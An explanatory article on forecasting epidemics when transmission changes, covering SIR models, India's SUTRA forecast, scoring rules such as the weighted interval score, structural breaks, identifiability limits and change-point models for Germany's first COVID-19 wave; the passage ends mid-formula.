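# Forecasting epidemics when transmission changes: single-phase and multi-phase models

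## Epidemic forecasts, transmission regimes and how forecasts are scored

Epidemic forecasting means estimating how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths an infectious disease will cause over the coming days, weeks or months. Health authorities use these estimates to allocate hospital capacity and to decide when to impose or lift restrictions. A forecaster typically fits a model to recent data and runs it forward, which assumes that the disease will keep spreading as it has recently. This assumption is reasonable within a regime, a period in which the rules governing transmission stay roughly constant, but it fails at a change point, or break, the date when one regime replaces another.

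SUTRA, a model fitted to daily case counts, underestimated India's second wave of COVID-19. When the scientists who ran it met a senior official coordinating the national response on 2 April 2021, they expected the wave to peak by the third week of April, most likely at around 100,000 new cases a day. Udayavani's *COVID-19 second wave in India may peak by mid-April, say scientists* (2021) reported a version of the forecast that afternoon, which included a steep decline by the end of May. By 3 May daily cases had passed three times the predicted number, according to IndBiz's *Indian scientists explain limitations of mathematical model to predict trajectory* (2021). On 7 May the count reached a record 414,188, according to health ministry figures reported in Inquirer's *India's daily COVID-19 cases rise by record 414,188* (2021). In *Scientists working on SUTRA model for charting trajectory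 of COVID-19*, a statement the government released that May, Agrawal, Kanitkar and Vidyasagar called the prediction incorrect and wrote that a model can predict with some certainty only so long as the virus's transmissibility does not change substantially.

The October 2022 revision of the model's main paper, *SUTRA* by Agrawal, Kanitkar and colleagues (2021), divides India's epidemic into 18 phases, each with its own parameter values. From 11 February 2021, as the Delta variant arrived, the estimated transmission rate doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 per day. In another phase, which began on 30 March, restrictions brought the rate down to 0.28, but the share of the population within the epidemic's reach jumped from 0.46 to 0.83, and the parameters took 25 days to settle. The scientists gave their forecast three days into that phase, when they had almost no data from it. They report that the same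 model later predicted the timing and height of the peak ten days ahead. The phases were fitted after the event, so their dates are estimates, not independent observations of when transmission changed.

### The SIR model

Most of the models that forecasters run are elaborations of the SIR model, which sorts a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. Textbooks label the recovered group R as well; the label Rec keeps it apart from the reproduction number. In the form that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *MP-PINN*, use for a single outbreak, the equations are:

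dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dRec/dt = γ I

Each line gives the change in one group per day. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The factor S/N reduces this number as the susceptible share of the population falls. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which infected people stop being infectious, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. The SUTRA team set γ = 0.1 per day, which gives an average infectious period of ten days.

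In a fully susceptible population, an infected person infects β people a day for 1/γ days, which gives β/γ infections per case. This is the basic reproduction number, R₀. The number of infections per case under current conditions is the effective reproduction number, R = (β/γ) × S/N, and the epidemic grows when R exceeds 1. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation simplifies to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Its solution is exponential growth at the rate r = β − γ. The same approximation works at any later moment over a short enough window, with r = βS/N − γ (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022, *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*).

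R and r both show whether an epidemic is growing, but R alone does not show how fast. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, R starts at 3 and r at 0.2 per day, so infections double every three and a half days. Raising β to 0.6 and γ to 0.2 leaves the starting R at 3 but doubles r to 0.4 per day, so infections double in half the time. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* calls R "strength" and r "speed", and Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, note that R carries no information about time. Forecasting next month's case count requires r, or R together with the timing of infections.

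A single-phase model gives β and γ one value each throughout the fit and the forecast. S, I and Rec still change from day to day, so the curve can rise, peak and fall, but it can turn down only when infections have used up enough susceptible people to bring βS/N below γ. Pellis and colleagues stress that lockdowns turned COVID-19 waves down long before susceptible people ran that low, by changing contact patterns. A multi-phase model lets β and γ take new values in successive phases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 26 models in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, and only three assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

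Nguyen and colleagues estimate N from the data because, they observe, it made little sense early in 2020 to count a whole national population as susceptible. SUTRA's "reach" serves the same purpose. A jump like India's in April 2021 is therefore a break even though β fell, because many more people became available to infect.

### What changes a regime

Government interventions produce the sharpest breaks in transmission. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that India's lockdown of late March 2020 cut β from 0.33 to 0.16, and that the end of restrictions in the summer of 2021 raised it from 0.27 to 0.58. People also stop wearing masks or start avoiding crowds without being ordered to, and these changes have no official date. A new variant raises β over weeks as it displaces its predecessor, though the transition can be short. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that Omicron raised β from 0.61 to 1.56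 with a transition of nine days. Weather and school terms change transmission seasonally.

Immunity is a more awkward case because the SIR equations already include part of it. People who recover never return to S, and modelling this needs no new parameters. The equations omit vaccination and waning immunity, so a modeller has to add them or treat them as a change of regime. Immunity also interacts with restrictions. Pellis and colleagues give the example of a disease with R₀ = 4 that control measures reduce to 2. With the measures in place, the epidemic shrinks once half the population is immune. If the measures are lifted, it grows again unless at least 75% are immune. At 60% immunity, lifting them would immediately raise R from 0.8 to 1.6, even though the virus had not changed.

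### Changes in reporting, and the delay before a report

Forecasters usually see only reported cases, which are new infections multiplied by the share that testing detects. The growth rate of reported cases is therefore r plus the growth rate of that share. If infections are flat and expanded testing doubles the detected share over two weeks, reported cases grow by about 5% a day. In an early epidemic with γ = 0.1, a rise in β from 0.10 to 0.15 produces the same curve.

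Case counts alone don't show which of the two has happened. Agrawal and colleagues prove that infinitely many histories of total infections are consistent with any one series of detected cases. Choosing among them requires outside evidence, and for India they used a survey of antibodies in blood samples from December 2020. Their finding that India detected about one infection in 32 almost throughout also depends on their rule that, when several detection rates fit a new phase, they use the one closest to the previous phase's rate. The model's totals agreed well with two other antibody surveys, which gives the estimate some independent support. Random swab surveys, hospital admissions and deaths can also provide outside evidence, since a testing drive affects them much less than case counts.

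The American data that Lopez and colleagues used contained many such disturbances. States changed their case definitions, laboratories gained capacity, home tests took people out of the official count, and health departments uploaded backlogs in a single day or revised old figures. When Lopez and colleagues dropped the weeks with revisions or outliers, their main results were essentially unchanged. That check deals with sudden anomalies but would miss a slow drift in the share of infections detected.

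Delay is a separate difficulty, because an infection appears in the statistics only after incubation, a decision to seek a test, the test itself and the paperwork. Deaths appear later still. In their study of London's first wave, *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed the average gap between a death and its official notification to be anywhere from 7 to 35 days, on top of the time from infection to death.

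A change in transmission doesn't appear in case data until the delay between infection and reporting has passed. If that delay is fixed at ten days and an epidemic is growing at 0.1 per day when a lockdown turns growth into decline, reported cases keep rising for ten more days, to 2.7 times their level on the day of the lockdown. A model fitted on day five would use only data from the old regime. Real delays differ from person to person, so even an abrupt change looks gradual in the data. The SUTRA team averages cases over a week to remove weekend dips, which blurs the change further.

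### Forecasts, projections and tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. It has an origin, the date the forecaster makes it, and a horizon, how far ahead it extends. A scenario projection is a claim about what would happen under stated assumptions, for instance that schools reopen in September and half of adults have been vaccinated. If schools stay shut, the reported outcome does not directly test the projection. The SUTRA scientists' statement also distinguishes predicting the future from working out alternate scenarios for different policy decisions.

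Forecasts can be tested in real time or retrospectively. In a real-time test, forecasters record their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Forecast hubs collect such forecasts from many teams in one format, combine them and score them. Lopez and colleagues scored about 9.7 million forecasts submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. In a retrospective test, forecasters compute the forecast after the event, using data up to a chosen past date. To imitate real-time forecasting, Rama and colleagues refitted their models to the data up to each week of London's first wave and forecast one to four weeks ahead.

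Even a careful retrospective imitation of real-time forecasting involves some hindsight. Rama and colleagues chose their study period, 16 February to 19 July 2020, to cover the whole wave, from growth through peak to decline, which nobody could have done in March 2020. Retrospective data also usually include late reports that were missing at the time. Records of real-time forecasts avoid these advantages, but they make poor experiments because hub teams joined and left, changed their methods and described them only briefly. Lopez and colleagues could not determine which features of a model had made it accurate.

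### Scoring a forecast

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, compares a single-number forecast ŷ with the outcome y. Nguyen and colleagues divide the absolute error |y − ŷ| by the average of the two, (y + ŷ)/2, and then average over days. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the maximum is 2. The name is slightly misleading, because a forecast that is too low scores worse than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 200, a forecast of 100 scores 0.67 and a forecast of 300 scores 0.40. sMAPE also ignores scale. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) object to percentage errors in general because forecasting 2 deaths when 4 occur counts the same as forecasting 200 when 400 occur.

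A forecast should also state its uncertainty, usually as intervals. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and it should be 95% for 95% intervals. Lower coverage means the forecasts are overconfident, and higher coverage means the intervals are wider than necessary. Average coverage over a long period can hide the failures that matter most here. In the US hub, for example, 95% intervals covered fewer than half of outcomes during the growth phases of three waves.

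The weighted interval score (WIS) combines accuracy and stated uncertainty in one number, in units of cases, with lower values better. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in the field. It starts from the interval score. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α (so α = 0.05 for a 95% interval), this is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. With K intervals and a median forecast m,

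WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of interval k. Bracher and colleagues recommend these weights, and they show that the score is proper: forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

A raw WIS is hard to interpret on its own because it grows with the size of the epidemic, so evaluators compare it with the WIS of a naive baseline. The US hub's baseline uses the latest weekly count as its median forecast for every future week and bases its intervals on the past errors of that rule.

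Suppose a town reports 100 cases this week. A single-phase model fitted to steady growth of 20% a week forecasts 120 for next week, with narrow prediction intervals, while the baseline forecasts 100, with wide intervals. But a more transmissible variant takes hold, and the town reports 180 cases next week.

| | Single-phase model | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 120 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 115 to 125 | 80 to 120 |
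| 95% interval | 105 to 135 | 10 to 190 |
| Absolute error | 60 | 80 |
| sMAPE | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Interval score, 50% | 10 + 4 × 55 = 230 | 40 + 4 × 60 = 280 |
| Interval score, 95% | 30 + 40 × 45 = 1,830 | 180 |
| WIS | 53.3 | 45.8 |

For the model, WIS is (½ × 60 + 0.25 × 230 + 0.025 × 1,830) / 2.5 = 53.3. The model has the better median and sMAPE, but its WIS is worse because the outcome lies far outside its 95% interval, which was much too narrow. Similarly, the baseline in the US hub beat most teams in periods of rapid change only because its intervals were wider.

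Dividing one score by the other gives 53.3/45.8 = 1.16, and a value above 1 means worse than the baseline. Hub evaluations use a more elaborate version, relative WIS, which averages such ratios over all pairs of models so that teams with missing weeks can still be compared. The result depends on the baseline, so a 0.9 from Lopez and colleagues, who use the last-value rule, is not directly comparable to a 0.9 from *EpiFlow*, which uses ARIMA, a statistical model that extrapolates from a series' own past.

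WIS also penalizes extreme misses, such as those caused by breaks, fairly lightly, because its penalty grows only in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome. The older logarithmic score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so its penalty for a confident miss has no upper limit. Bracher and colleagues prefer WIS for a disease as hard to predict as COVID-19, but concede that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single misguided forecast could have severe consequences.

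## Why one fixed set of parameters fails after a break

After a break, a single-phase model keeps using the growth rate fitted to earlier data, even though that rate no longer applies. Because epidemic growth compounds, the error grows with each day of the forecast. Part of the problem comes from holding β and γ fixed, which a model with more phases could avoid. The rest affects any model fitted to case counts alone.

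### How the error compounds

Suppose a lockdown abruptly lowers the growth rate of infections from r₁ to r₂, and reports lag infections by d days. A forecaster who extends the old trend on the day of the lockdown will be right for d days. From then on the forecast pulls away from the outcome at a rate of r₁ − r₂ per day, and at any horizon h longer than d it is too high by the factor

exp((r₁ − r₂)(h − d)).

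With r₁ = 0.10, r₂ = −0.05, d = 10 and 1,000 reported cases on the day of the lockdown, the forecast for day 14 is 4,055 cases, about 1.8 times the outcome of 2,226. The forecast for day 28 is 16,445 cases, about 15 times the outcome of 1,105. The error grows because doubling the horizon raises the time spent in the new regime from 4 days to 18.

A forecast made a little later, on day ten, does worse. Reported cases are still growing but are about to fall, so the forecast is wrong from the start. It is 8 times too high after two weeks and 67 times too high after four. If growth speeds up instead, for example because restrictions end, the forecast is too low by the same factors.

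The formula assumes exponential growth before and after an abrupt break, and the same delay for everyone. In a large epidemic, an SIR forecast would slow down as susceptible people ran out, so it would not reach the most extreme values. Adding phases does not by itself remove the error, because on the day of the lockdown a multi-phase model has no data from the new phase either. It can do better than a single-phase model only if its user supplies an estimate of r₂ from elsewhere, such as the effect of an earlier lockdown.

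### Fits that span the break

Forecasting remains difficult after reported cases turn. Forecasters often estimate growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the last 14 days of cases. For about two weeks after the turn, that window contains data from before and after it, so the fitted slope averages the two growth rates. The table uses the same rates as before and starts each forecast from the latest count.

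| Days since reported cases turned | Fitted growth per day | Actual growth per day | Error of a 14-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0% | about to become −5% | 8.2 times too high |
| 4 | +6.4% | −5% | 4.9 times too high |
| 8 | +0.1% | −5% | 2.0 times too high |
| 10 | −2.7% | −5% | 1.4 times too high |
| 13 | −5.0% | −5% | none |

After four days of decline, the fit still gives growth of 6.4% a day. A simple average of the daily changes in the window would give 5.4%. The fitted rate is higher because least squares gives the most weight to changes in the middle of the window and the least to those at its ends, including the newest. The fitted rate does not become negative until the ninth day of decline, 19 days after the lockdown.

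This example has no noise and only one break. A 14-day window eventually contains only data from after the break, whereas a single-phase model fitted to the whole epidemic continues to average over both regimes. A multi-phase model avoids this averaging if it places the break correctly. If it dates the break too early, the new phase includes data from the old regime, and the model again averages over both.

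### First misses and runs of misses

Economists had studied this pattern long before COVID-19. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) asked why forecasts sometimes do much worse than a model's past performance would suggest. They named unanticipated location shifts "the key culprit". A location shift is a change in the average level around which a variable moves. The nearest equivalent in an epidemic is a change in the average growth rate, like the fall from 0.10 to −0.05 above.

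*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) uses a simple example to show why forecasts can fail after a break even if the forecaster knew the exact process that generated the data before it. Suppose a variable fluctuates around a mean θ, which then moves to θ*. The forecasts will be off by θ* − θ on average until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ.

A model that leaves out relevant variables forecasts about as well as its past fit suggests, provided that nothing shifts. If the mean stays the same but the other coefficients change, forecast errors get larger but are not systematically too high or too low. A close fit to past cases is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will stay accurate after a break, and a crude model will not necessarily forecast badly.

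In *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry argue that an unanticipated shift causes the initial forecast miss, and that failure to adjust afterwards turns it into systematic failure. Their example is a forecast of total deaths in Italy made with data up to 5 March 2020. Within two days, deaths were far above the forecast's 80% interval. A forecast made with one more day of data was close to the path that deaths then took. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their own method, so it shows that quick recovery is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens.

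The theory comes from linear models of economic series and fits epidemics imperfectly. Growth rates drift as immunity builds up, and a constant error in the growth rate becomes a compounding error in cases. In both settings, however, any model without advance knowledge of the shift will make an initial error, but only a model that keeps its old parameters will continue to err in the same direction. Methods that adapt quickly avoid these repeated errors, but their forecasts are noisier in stable periods.

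Clements and Hendry add that whether a break occurs depends on both the model and the world. When the coefficients of a process shift, a model with constant coefficients breaks down. Adding terms that switch on at the right date prevents this, because the model's parameters then describe both periods. Multi-phase models work in much the same way, and the modeller has to know or estimate the date.

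### How much old data to keep

Discarding all the data from before a break can make forecasts worse, even though those data bias the fit, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. They split a forecast's expected squared error into unavoidable noise, squared bias from using pre-break data, and the imprecision of estimating parameters from a limited sample. Starting the window earlier always increases the bias, but it also reduces the imprecision if the older data were no noisier than the new. Including some old data therefore helps when the break is small, when noise increases at the break, or when there are few observations after it.

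The lockdown example shows the trade-off. Suppose that daily counts scatter around their trend by about 10%, and that reported cases turned four days ago. A line through the four new points has the right slope on average, but its standard error is 0.045 per day, nearly as large as the decline itself. The 14-day line has a standard error of only 0.007, but it is biased upward by 0.114, so it is better to discard the old data. If the lockdown had merely cut growth from 0.10 to 0.05, the bias would be 0.038, and the 14-day line would be more accurate. With this much noise, discarding the old data is better when the growth rate changes by more than about 0.06 per day.

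Pesaran and Timmermann ran simulations in which the date and size of the break were unknown, as they are in practice, with samples of 100 to 200 observations. Calculating the best amount of pre-break data to include generally gave slightly worse forecasts than using only the data after the estimated break, because errors in the estimated date and size made the calculation inaccurate. For small breaks, averaging forecasts from many windows worked better. The estimated dates also tended to be too early. When a large break came at observation 75 out of 100, the average estimate was 62, so the window after the estimated break contained a good deal of pre-break data.

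The proofs assume that the predictors are independent of past random errors and that no further break occurs during the forecast. Epidemics violate the first assumption, because an unexpected cluster of infections today causes more infections tomorrow. The single-break simulations also had at least 25 observations after the break, whereas the SUTRA team had three days of data from a new phase when it gave its forecast in April 2021.

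The trade-off applies to every model that estimates its parameters from recent data. Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, note that estimates of R are highly sensitive to how the modeller divides time into pieces. The problem is acute for multi-phase models because their forecasts depend on the newest phase, which has the least data. A prior range for that phase's parameters can make up for some of the missing observations if the range is right.

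### Lower transmission mistaken for exhaustion of susceptible people

Refitting does not help if the model attributes a downturn to the wrong cause. Since r = βS/N − γ, the infection curve determines βS/N but not β and S/N separately. With γ = 0.1, growth at 0.10 per day means βS/N is 0.20, and decline at 0.05 per day means it is 0.05. The lockdown may have cut β from 0.20 to 0.05 while nearly everyone remained susceptible, or β may still be 0.20 and S/N may have dropped to a quarter because three quarters of the population have been infected.

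What happens when the lockdown ends depends on why R fell to 0.5. If β had fallen, R returns to 2 and the epidemic grows again. If the number of susceptible people had fallen instead, R stays at 0.5 and the epidemic keeps shrinking.

With β fixed, a single-phase model can produce a downturn only through a shortage of susceptible people. When the reported cases are far too few to have caused that shortage in a whole country, a model that estimates N can fit the curve only with an N much smaller than the country's population.

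For Germany's first wave, an SIR model with constant β implies a population far smaller than the country's. *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) uses an initial growth rate of 0.273 per day and an infectious period of eight days, which give R₀ = 3.18. With that R₀ and constant β, 32% of the population is infectious at the peak. The number of infectious cases in Germany peaked at about 39,060, so the implied population is 121,200, fewer than two in every thousand Germans. In a population of that size, the epidemic would have ended after about 115,000 infections, with hardly anyone left to infect. The paper says the population figure is too low because preventive measures were already in force, and suggests reading it partly as a reduction in the number of susceptible people by those measures.

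Some modellers deliberately treat interventions as reducing the population at risk, N. *The Effect of Population Size for Pathogen Transmission on Prediction of COVID-19* (2020) uses the size of this population to measure how strong interventions are. This can describe a lockdown reasonably well while it lasts. But the people a lockdown protects are still susceptible, so a forecast that leaves them out of N will miss the rebound when they return to normal contact.

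Allowing the transmission rate β to change does not guarantee a realistic estimate of the effective population N. *Discontinuous transitions of social distancing in SIR model* (2020) allows for abrupt changes in distancing but still estimates effective populations at less than a tenth of the real ones in all three countries it studies. Halving the assumed fatality rate doubles these estimates.

### Why the case curve cannot settle the question

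If β and γ are constant, perfect data on new infections determine both, as *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* confirms for the basic SIR model. Depletion of susceptible people changes the curve of new infections differently than a sudden lockdown would. The cause of a slowdown becomes ambiguous once β can vary.

In *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data*, Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2009) proved that an SIR model can fit almost any smooth curve of infections exactly if the transmission rate β can vary over time. The one condition is that infections never fall faster than the recovery rate γ, since even with no transmission they decline only as people recover.

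The proof starts by rearranging the equation for infections to give the susceptible share:

S/N = (I′/I + γ) / β,

where I′ is the daily change in I. Substituting this into the equation for S leaves an equation in which β is the only unknown. It has an exact solution for each starting value of β below a certain ceiling, and there are infinitely many such values. Choosing one amounts to choosing how many people were susceptible at the start. Each choice gives a different history of transmission and depletion, and all of them reproduce the same infections.

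A case curve may still show when transmission changed, even if it cannot determine the level of β. Pollicott and colleagues applied their method to measles in the UK from 1948 to 1956, using widely different starting values. The long-run trend in β depended on the starting value, but a yearly cycle and a cycle of three peaks a year, which matched the school holidays, appeared every time.

Incomplete reporting adds another unknown. *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting* (Bergström, Favero and Britton, 2026) studies an SIR model with constant parameters in which a share p of infections is reported and a share π of the population is immune at the start. If γ is known and two epidemics start with the same number of reported infections, their reported curves are identical whenever β/p and β(1 − π) are the same in both. An epidemic with R₀ = 1.9, 30% prior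 immunity and 40% reporting therefore produces the same reported curve as one with R₀ = 1.33, no prior immunity and 28% reporting. (The paper's second example, with R₀ = 1.14 and 24% reporting, does not satisfy the second condition.) If any one of β, p and π is known, the other two can be determined, and a survey of immunity or current infections can provide the missing information.

A constant reporting share has no effect on early growth, so it cannot be estimated from early case counts. According to *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, the share can be estimated later, as growth stops being exponential and the curve bends. If people had started to avoid each other and a constant-β model treated the resulting bend as depletion of susceptible people, its estimate of the share would be wrong too.

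Noisy data can make R₀ hard to estimate even when transmission doesn't change. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021), Melikechi, Young and colleagues simulated an epidemic with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, so that R₀ was 3, and refitted the model to 1,000 noisy versions of the data. The fits estimated β − γ closely, but their estimates of R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until over half the population had been infected. The exact range depends on the noise, which was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day in a population of ten million. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) likewise finds that R₀ and the final size of an outbreak are often hard to estimate, while the initial growth rate and the timing and height of the peak are easier.

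Fixing the recovery rate γ from clinical evidence removes much of the uncertainty that Melikechi and colleagues describe, but it does not show whether a downturn comes from a fall in the transmission rate β or in the susceptible population S. A single-phase model holds β constant, so it can only explain the downturn by a fall in S, which is wrong when a change in behaviour caused it. A multi-phase model can represent either explanation, but choosing between them requires outside evidence, such as the antibody survey that the SUTRA team used for India.

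### Why turning points resist prediction

A forecaster may know that a lockdown is slowing growth but still be unable to say whether cases will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) state in the abstract of *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast an epidemic's turning point while the epidemic is still spreading.

Their model adds a confined group to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they do essential work or break the rules. While infections are still a small part of the population, the growth rate moves gradually from β − γ towards

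βp/(p + q) − γ.

If this final rate is negative, the epidemic peaks and declines. If it is positive, confinement only slows the epidemic, which keeps growing until too few susceptible people remain. Growth slows at first in both cases, so an early slowdown does not prove that the measures are sufficient.

The estimates for Spain show how similar the two cases can look. Castro and colleagues give median values of β = 0.425, γ = 0.021, q = 0.062 and p = 0.007, all per day, which produce a final growth rate of +0.022. Lowering p to 0.003 makes the growth rate slightly negative. By their formula, the two epidemics differ by only 6% in active cases after 18 days of confinement, but by day 60 the one with the higher p has twice as many. The epidemic with the lower p peaks at about day 87, while the other keeps growing.

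When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed, they found a 26% probability that the epidemic would peak under the measures then in place. At one limit of their 95% interval the curve flattened, and at the other it grew exponentially. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak does not show that 26% was too low.

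Better data would not necessarily have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues generated noise-free data from their own model, with the parameter values above, and fitted the growing phase, but the range of possible futures was still wide. The probability of control was only 3%, so in this case there was little doubt about whether the epidemic would come under control, and the uncertainty was mainly about how large it would become. Prediction is hardest near the threshold, where a small change in p or q reverses the outcome.

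The study's estimate of γ implies that cases remained active for about 48 days, much longer than people with COVID-19 are usually infectious. The study describes such parameters as effective values, not direct measurements. Its prior ranges for p and q were also wide, from 0 to 5 per day. Tighter ranges, based for instance on mobile phone records of people's movements, might have narrowed the forecast.

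Still, a single fixed set of parameters cannot explain the result, because the model already has separate regimes before and after confinement and takes the date of the break as known. Castro and colleagues expect the same sensitivity in other SIR-type models, but accept that such models may give reliable near-term probabilities as long as transmission conditions stay the same. The SUTRA team reported predicting India's 2021 peak ten days ahead, which is consistent with that limit.

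### Why resurgence is detected later than decline

A rise in transmission is usually harder to detect than a fall. In *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, Parag and Donnelly (2022) compared how quickly case counts show R rising above 1 and falling below it. They assumed perfect reporting, so the delays they found come from the randomness of transmission.

In a renewal model, the number of new cases on a given day varies randomly around R times the current infectiousness, a weighted sum of recent cases. If λ is the total infectiousness over the days used for the estimate, the standard error of R is at least √(R/λ). Near R = 1, this minimum is 0.2 when λ is 25 and 0.05 when λ is 400. When λ is 25, a rise in R from 0.9 to 1.2 is hard to tell from chance. Governments usually impose restrictions when cases are high, so forecasters can soon tell whether R has fallen.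 A resurgence typically begins after a period of decline, when cases are few and a change in R is harder to detect.

To measure the delay, Parag and Donnelly simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases. For each epidemic, they compared an estimate based only on the data available on the day with one based on the whole epidemic. The first estimate showed changes later than the second, and this lag was 5 to 10 times longer for resurgence than for decline. For resurgence, it was roughly one generation time, the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Reporting delays add to the lag, and the forecast error keeps compounding during that time.

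The asymmetry comes from low case numbers, not from the direction of the change. If R rises across the whole population while cases are high, the rise can be detected without much delay. Even then, the growth of a new variant can go undetected. For example, a variant might account for 10% of current infectiousness and have an R of 1.5, while the older strains have an R of 0.9. The overall R is then 0.96, so total cases fall while infections with the variant grow by half each generation. Separate data for each group can reveal such growth sooner. *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* proposes an alternative to R for detecting resurgences and applies it to COVID-19 data from six places where they began locally.

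Parag and Donnelly assume that the generation time is known, and they leave out the detailed structure of people's contacts. Their starting assumptions give more weight to values of R above 1, which should make resurgence easier to detect, so the delays they report are, if anything, too short. The limit applies to any method that relies on case counts, however many phases it has. Parag and Donnelly conclude that better and more varied surveillance, including wastewater testing, would help more than further refining the models that process routine case data.

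## How multi-phase models represent a change in transmission

A multi-phase model keeps the SIR equations but lets the transmission rate β change in steps. If change points τ₁, τ₂ and so on divide the epidemic into phases, then

β(t) = βₚ for τₚ₋₁ ≤ t < τₚ,

and infections grow at the rate βₚS/N − γ during phase p. The susceptible, infected and recovered groups carry over at each change point, so someone who recovered in the first phase is still immune in the third. Nguyen and colleagues put the same idea into a neural network with two phases, while other models let β drift a little every day.

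A modeller has to choose when the phases change, what values βₚ may take, and which phase to use for the forecast.

In *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (2020), Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues made these choices explicit for Germany's first wave. They used Bayesian inference, which combines a prior distribution for each unknown quantity with the data to give a posterior distribution. Their estimates are posterior medians with 95% credible intervals, which contain 95% of the posterior probability.

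### When the phases change

German authorities cancelled large events around 9 March 2020, closed schools and most shops on 16 March, and imposed a far-reaching contact ban on 23 March. Huang, Morsomme and colleagues (2024) warn in *Detecting changes in the transmission rate of a stochastic epidemic model* that setting a model's change points to policy dates like these can bias the results, because it ignores the lag before a measure takes effect and rules out changes that no policy caused.

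Dehning and colleagues treated the date of each change point as unknown and gave it a bell-shaped prior centred on the date of the corresponding measure. The standard deviation was three days for the first date and one day for the other two. At each change point, β changes linearly to its new value over a short ramp, whose length has a prior median of three days. The ramp allows for German states announcing some policies on different days, and it can also account for gradual changes in behaviour.

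The table shows the estimates inferred from cases reported up to 21 April. The prior ranges for the dates extend two standard deviations either side of the centre.

| Measure | Prior for the date | Inferred date | Prior median of β | Inferred β | Growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.40 | 0.43 (0.35–0.51) | +0.30 |
| Large events cancelled | 9 March ± 6 days | 6 March (2–9) | 0.20 | 0.25 (0.20–0.30) | +0.12 |
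| Schools and most shops closed | 16 March ± 2 days | 15 March (13–17) | 0.125 | 0.15 (0.12–0.20) | +0.02 |
| Contact ban | 23 March ± 2 days | 23 March (20–25) | 0.0625 | 0.09 (0.06–0.13) | −0.03 |

Infections decline steadily only when β is below γ, which Dehning and colleagues estimated at 0.13. By their estimates, β fell below γ at the third change, and they concluded that Germany had needed all three steps to stop exponential growth.

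The estimated dates are less reliable than the growth rates. For the third change, the posterior interval is no narrower than the prior, so the close match with the contact ban comes largely from the prior. Dehning and colleagues refitted the model with wider priors on the dates and got nearly the same growth rates, which suggests that the rates don't depend much on the priors on the dates.

The inferred dates also depend on the reporting delay. Case data show when the reported curve bends, and the model subtracts the delay to estimate when transmission changed. The delay's prior median was 8 days, but its posterior median was 11.4 days, close to the top of the prior range. With an 8-day delay, the same bends would imply changes about three days later. Because the priors on the second and third dates were tight, the model could fit the bends more easily by lengthening the delay than by moving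 the dates.

The full effect of a measure appears in reported cases after about two weeks, which is the sum of the 11.4-day delay and the three-day ramp. The same lag applies when restrictions end. Dehning and colleagues warned that if lifting restrictions restarted growth, the country would be "effectively blind" to it for nearly two weeks. They advised waiting to lift them until active cases were low enough for two weeks of growth to be harmless.

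When an epidemic is growing quickly, changing the timing of a drop in transmission by a few days can greatly change the number of cases. In a simulation based on the first two weeks of March, Dehning and colleagues cut β to a tenth of its initial value on 16 March. Moving that cut five days earlier or later changed cumulative cases more than threefold. This is roughly consistent with the growth rate of 0.28 per day, at which infections quadruple in five days. The length of the ramp had little effect as long as its midpoint stayed on the same day.

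### The dispute over Germany's turning point

Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models*, disputed the claim that the contact ban was necessary to stop growth. They used the dates when patients' symptoms began instead of the report dates, because the delay between the two had changed during the wave. In a model that assumes a constant delay, such a change would look like a change in transmission.

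About 28% of the German symptom dates were missing, so Küchenhoff and colleagues estimated them statistically. They then worked back to the dates of infection, assuming a median incubation period of 5.1 days, and fitted a piecewise trend to the result. On a logarithmic scale, this trend is a chain of straight lines:

log Y(t) = a + b₁t + Σ cₖ (t − τₖ)₊,

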